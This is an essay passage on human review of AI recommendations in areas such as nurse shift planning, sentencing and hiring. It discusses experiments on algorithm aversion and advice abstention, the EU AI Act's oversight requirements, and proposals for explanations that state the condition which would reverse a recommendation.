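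Somebody usually has to decide the rejected cases too, because a ward still needs a plan after its manager declines a suggestion. If the reviewer decides the 105 rejected cases herself and gets 80 per cent of them right, she adds 84 right decisions, which brings the total to 939 out of 1,000. Approving everything would have given 900, so to do better she has to get more than 45 of the 105 right, or about 43 per cent.

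This gets harder as the system improves. If 990 of the 1,000 outputs are right, a reviewer with the same rejection rates catches 6 wrong outputs and rejects about 50 good ones. Her own decisions on those cases would have to be right about 89 per cent of the time to match the result of approving everything. A review that helps with a mediocre system can therefore do harm when the system is excellent, unless the remaining errors are especially serious or the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

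### People use a forecast more when they can change it

The power to overrule a system can also make people more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

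In the first two experiments, the researchers varied how far people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it:

| What people could change | Chose the model, first experiment (288 people) | Chose the model, second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
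| Each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

(The first experiment also had a fourth group, who saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.)

People who could make changes also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model, which was better than they were. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more likely to choose to use it unadjusted in the second (30 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to). The average error in the second round was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who ignored it.

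These results suggest that people are more willing to use a good model when they can adjust its forecasts, but they don't show that people corrected its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the forecasts worse. A change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model when they were limited to that change as when they could change forecasts by 10. An employer could exploit this by giving staff a control that makes them comfortable with a system but has almost no effect on its decisions.

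The participants also saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used, so they had no equivalent of a laboratory report or a colleague's wishes. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may improve accuracy when the forecaster has important information the model lacks. In that case, a tight limit on changes would prevent the most useful ones.

The effect also occurs with human advice. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose a statistical model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

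Letting people adjust an AI system's recommendations may do more for acceptance than explaining them. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that let people adjust a system's recommendations and offered them explanations. Being able to adjust the recommendations increased people's trust, sense of understanding and compliance. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complex. Their effect depended on how well a person could handle complex tasks, and for some people they could reduce trust and compliance.

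### An adviser that sometimes withholds advice

A system can also leave some decisions to the person by offering no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's use of the advice they do get. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing an investment or a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds.

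For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group saw the message "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions. The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, though in fact they chose the two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option:

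| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between self-rated experts and people who rated their skills lower was statistically significant, but the drop in the lower-rated group was not significant by itself. Self-rated experts seem to have listened less over time to an AI that always gave advice. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to that AI's answer about 57 per cent of the time at first and 41 per cent later. With an AI that sometimes withheld advice, the rate rose from about 61 to 67 per cent.

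Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing another recommendation when one already has a firm opinion. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.14 out of 5, against 2.64). But in their model, the lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra switching, much less than the 15-point difference in the table, so something else probably contributed.

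The AI always recommended a good option, so the experiment can't show whether these people would also have followed bad advice more often. A system that withholds its least reliable advice might make experts more receptive and also raise the average quality of the advice it gives. Withholding advice at random wouldn't change that average.

### What a real power to reject requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in the power to reject advice. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

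These rules start to apply to the listed uses in employment, as well as to credit scoring, on 2 December 2027. Even then, a shift-planning program may fall outside them. The employment category covers, for example, programs that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, but the prototype in the nursing study allocated shifts according to staffing needs.

Overseers need more than a button for overruling the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight that draws partly on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs enough *understanding* to recognise when to intervene and enough *control* to do so. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need suitable knowledge and motivation, and that organisations must give them time, resources and clear responsibilities.

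A person can lack any of these while having the others. John Jones's physician understood that penicillin was the wrong choice but needed a signature she couldn't get. Her colleague who prescribes whatever appears on the screen may have the authority he needs but lacks the motivation to use it. People working with software often lack time. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that several AI coding agents ask a person to approve or deny a command when the person can't realistically assess its consequences in the time available.

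Gaube and colleagues warn of an *illusion of control*, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. This can be worse for the reviewer than having no role, because she may take the blame for an error she could neither detect nor stop.

Training and interface design can help with motivation, but people may not welcome them. In a later experiment by Buçinca and two colleagues, which Lumbroso cites, people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. This reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that let them see the recommendation first, much as participants who judged plates of food had preferred the lists.

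### Advice that states what would reverse it

A planner could check advice more easily if it told her what to look for. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision an AI system makes on someone's behalf should come with the condition under which it would have been different, in a form that a third party can test. A full record would contain the alternatives, the recommendation, the reason for it, the degree of confidence and the condition that would reverse it. For the ward, it might look like this invented example:

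> We recommend giving Anna the day off on 7 March instead of the early shift. We also considered leaving the plan unchanged. The shift needs five nurses and has six. Our confidence is medium because absences have been high this week. We would recommend keeping Anna on the shift if another nurse calls in sick or the forecast rises to six.

The planner can do much more with this than with "reduction of overstaffing". If a colleague has just phoned in sick, the planner can see at once that the recommendation no longer holds, without knowing how the forecast works. She might still have to object that Anna wants the shift, since an explanation can include only conditions that the program takes into account.

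A program could also invent a convincing condition that has nothing to do with how it makes recommendations. Lumbroso therefore suggests a test. First, someone who wasn't involved reads the record and predicts what the program would recommend if a particular fact changed. Then the same program repeats the original task, once unchanged and once with the new fact. If it still gives Anna the day off after a nurse calls in sick, the stated condition may have played no part in the recommendation, although the program may also have lacked some information that it had the first time. The test should also include an irrelevant change, such as a new colour for the ward's walls. If that changes the recommendation, the record has probably left something out.

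Passing the test is good evidence that the record is faithful, but not that the system's choices are right. Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with examples from his own software projects but presents no controlled evidence that it improves decisions, so the claim that it would help a planner is untested.

Lumbroso wants people to give reasons too, because refusals can be as faulty as recommendations. In Virginia, judges sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes receive a form on which a box is checked if a risk score favours an alternative to prison. They can follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a written reason, because either choice counts as complying with the state's guidelines. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, which Lumbroso discusses, found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than those they gave white defendants with the same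 risk score.

The judges could reject the recommendation, and how they used that discretion was associated with a racial disparity. The records don't show why a judge departed from a particular recommendation, and researchers found the pattern only by analysing many cases together. Their study doesn't establish that the risk score made the disparity worse. Lumbroso also concedes that requiring reasons might not have reduced the disparity, because people can make a biased decision and justify it afterwards.

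### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight often lead reviewers to approve a system's output without properly checking it. He also warned that if even careful reviewers can't reliably do the checking a policy assigns to them, the promise of human review may persuade the public to accept a system that should not be in use. Officials can then shift responsibility to the reviewer who makes the final decision, while the reviewer can shift it to the system.

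An experiment on hiring gives some reason to take this worry seriously. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, participants assessed fictional job applications with advice from an AI system. The researchers compared several forms of control over the system with a comparison group. Participants used the advice more under every form of control, but the difference was statistically significant only for verification by a third party. If people rely more on advice that somebody else has supposedly checked, a careless check does more harm than no check, because it makes everyone who uses the advice afterwards less cautious.

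Defenders of oversight can reply that having one reviewer approve one output at a time is a poor way to do it. Gaube and colleagues describe additional layers, in which developers can monitor a system's results over weeks and retrain it, and compliance officers can enforce legal requirements. These layers could detect a pattern like the one in Virginia, which no judge could have seen in a single case. Gaube and colleagues also consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing a reviewer would not alone count as success.

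A hospital could test whether its planners catch wrong suggestions by mixing 20 that it knows to be wrong into a training exercise and counting how many the planners decline. If they approve 18 of the 20, the hospital should not tell patients or staff that its planners check the system's suggestions. This reply accepts much of Green's criticism, because it requires an organisation to prove that human review works before relying on it.

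Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that decisions requiring an explanation, such as refusing a loan, should not be left to machine learning at all. Explanations are supposed to give people control by letting them accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. But Robbins argues that people can use an explanation this way only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. If they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

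This would avoid many bad reviews, but the argument holds only if people can list the acceptable considerations in advance. The pathologist who corrected PEIRS could recognise what was wrong with a comment about one patient without having a complete set of rules for all patients. A ward manager can see that a suggestion ignores a colleague's circumstances, even if she could never write down every circumstance that matters. Explanations can help people who are able to recognise a bad reason when they see it. Robbins's argument is stronger where nobody can, because the reviewer then has no basis for using the power to reject.

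Some objections concern how an organisation uses a system, however good its outputs are. One participant in the nursing study worried that the personnel department could use optimised plans to justify cutting staff. A ward manager can't prevent that by rejecting suggestions about single shifts. She would need a say in what the hospital may use the plans for. The nurses who work the shifts would need one too, and their right to contest a decision is separate from her power to overrule the program.
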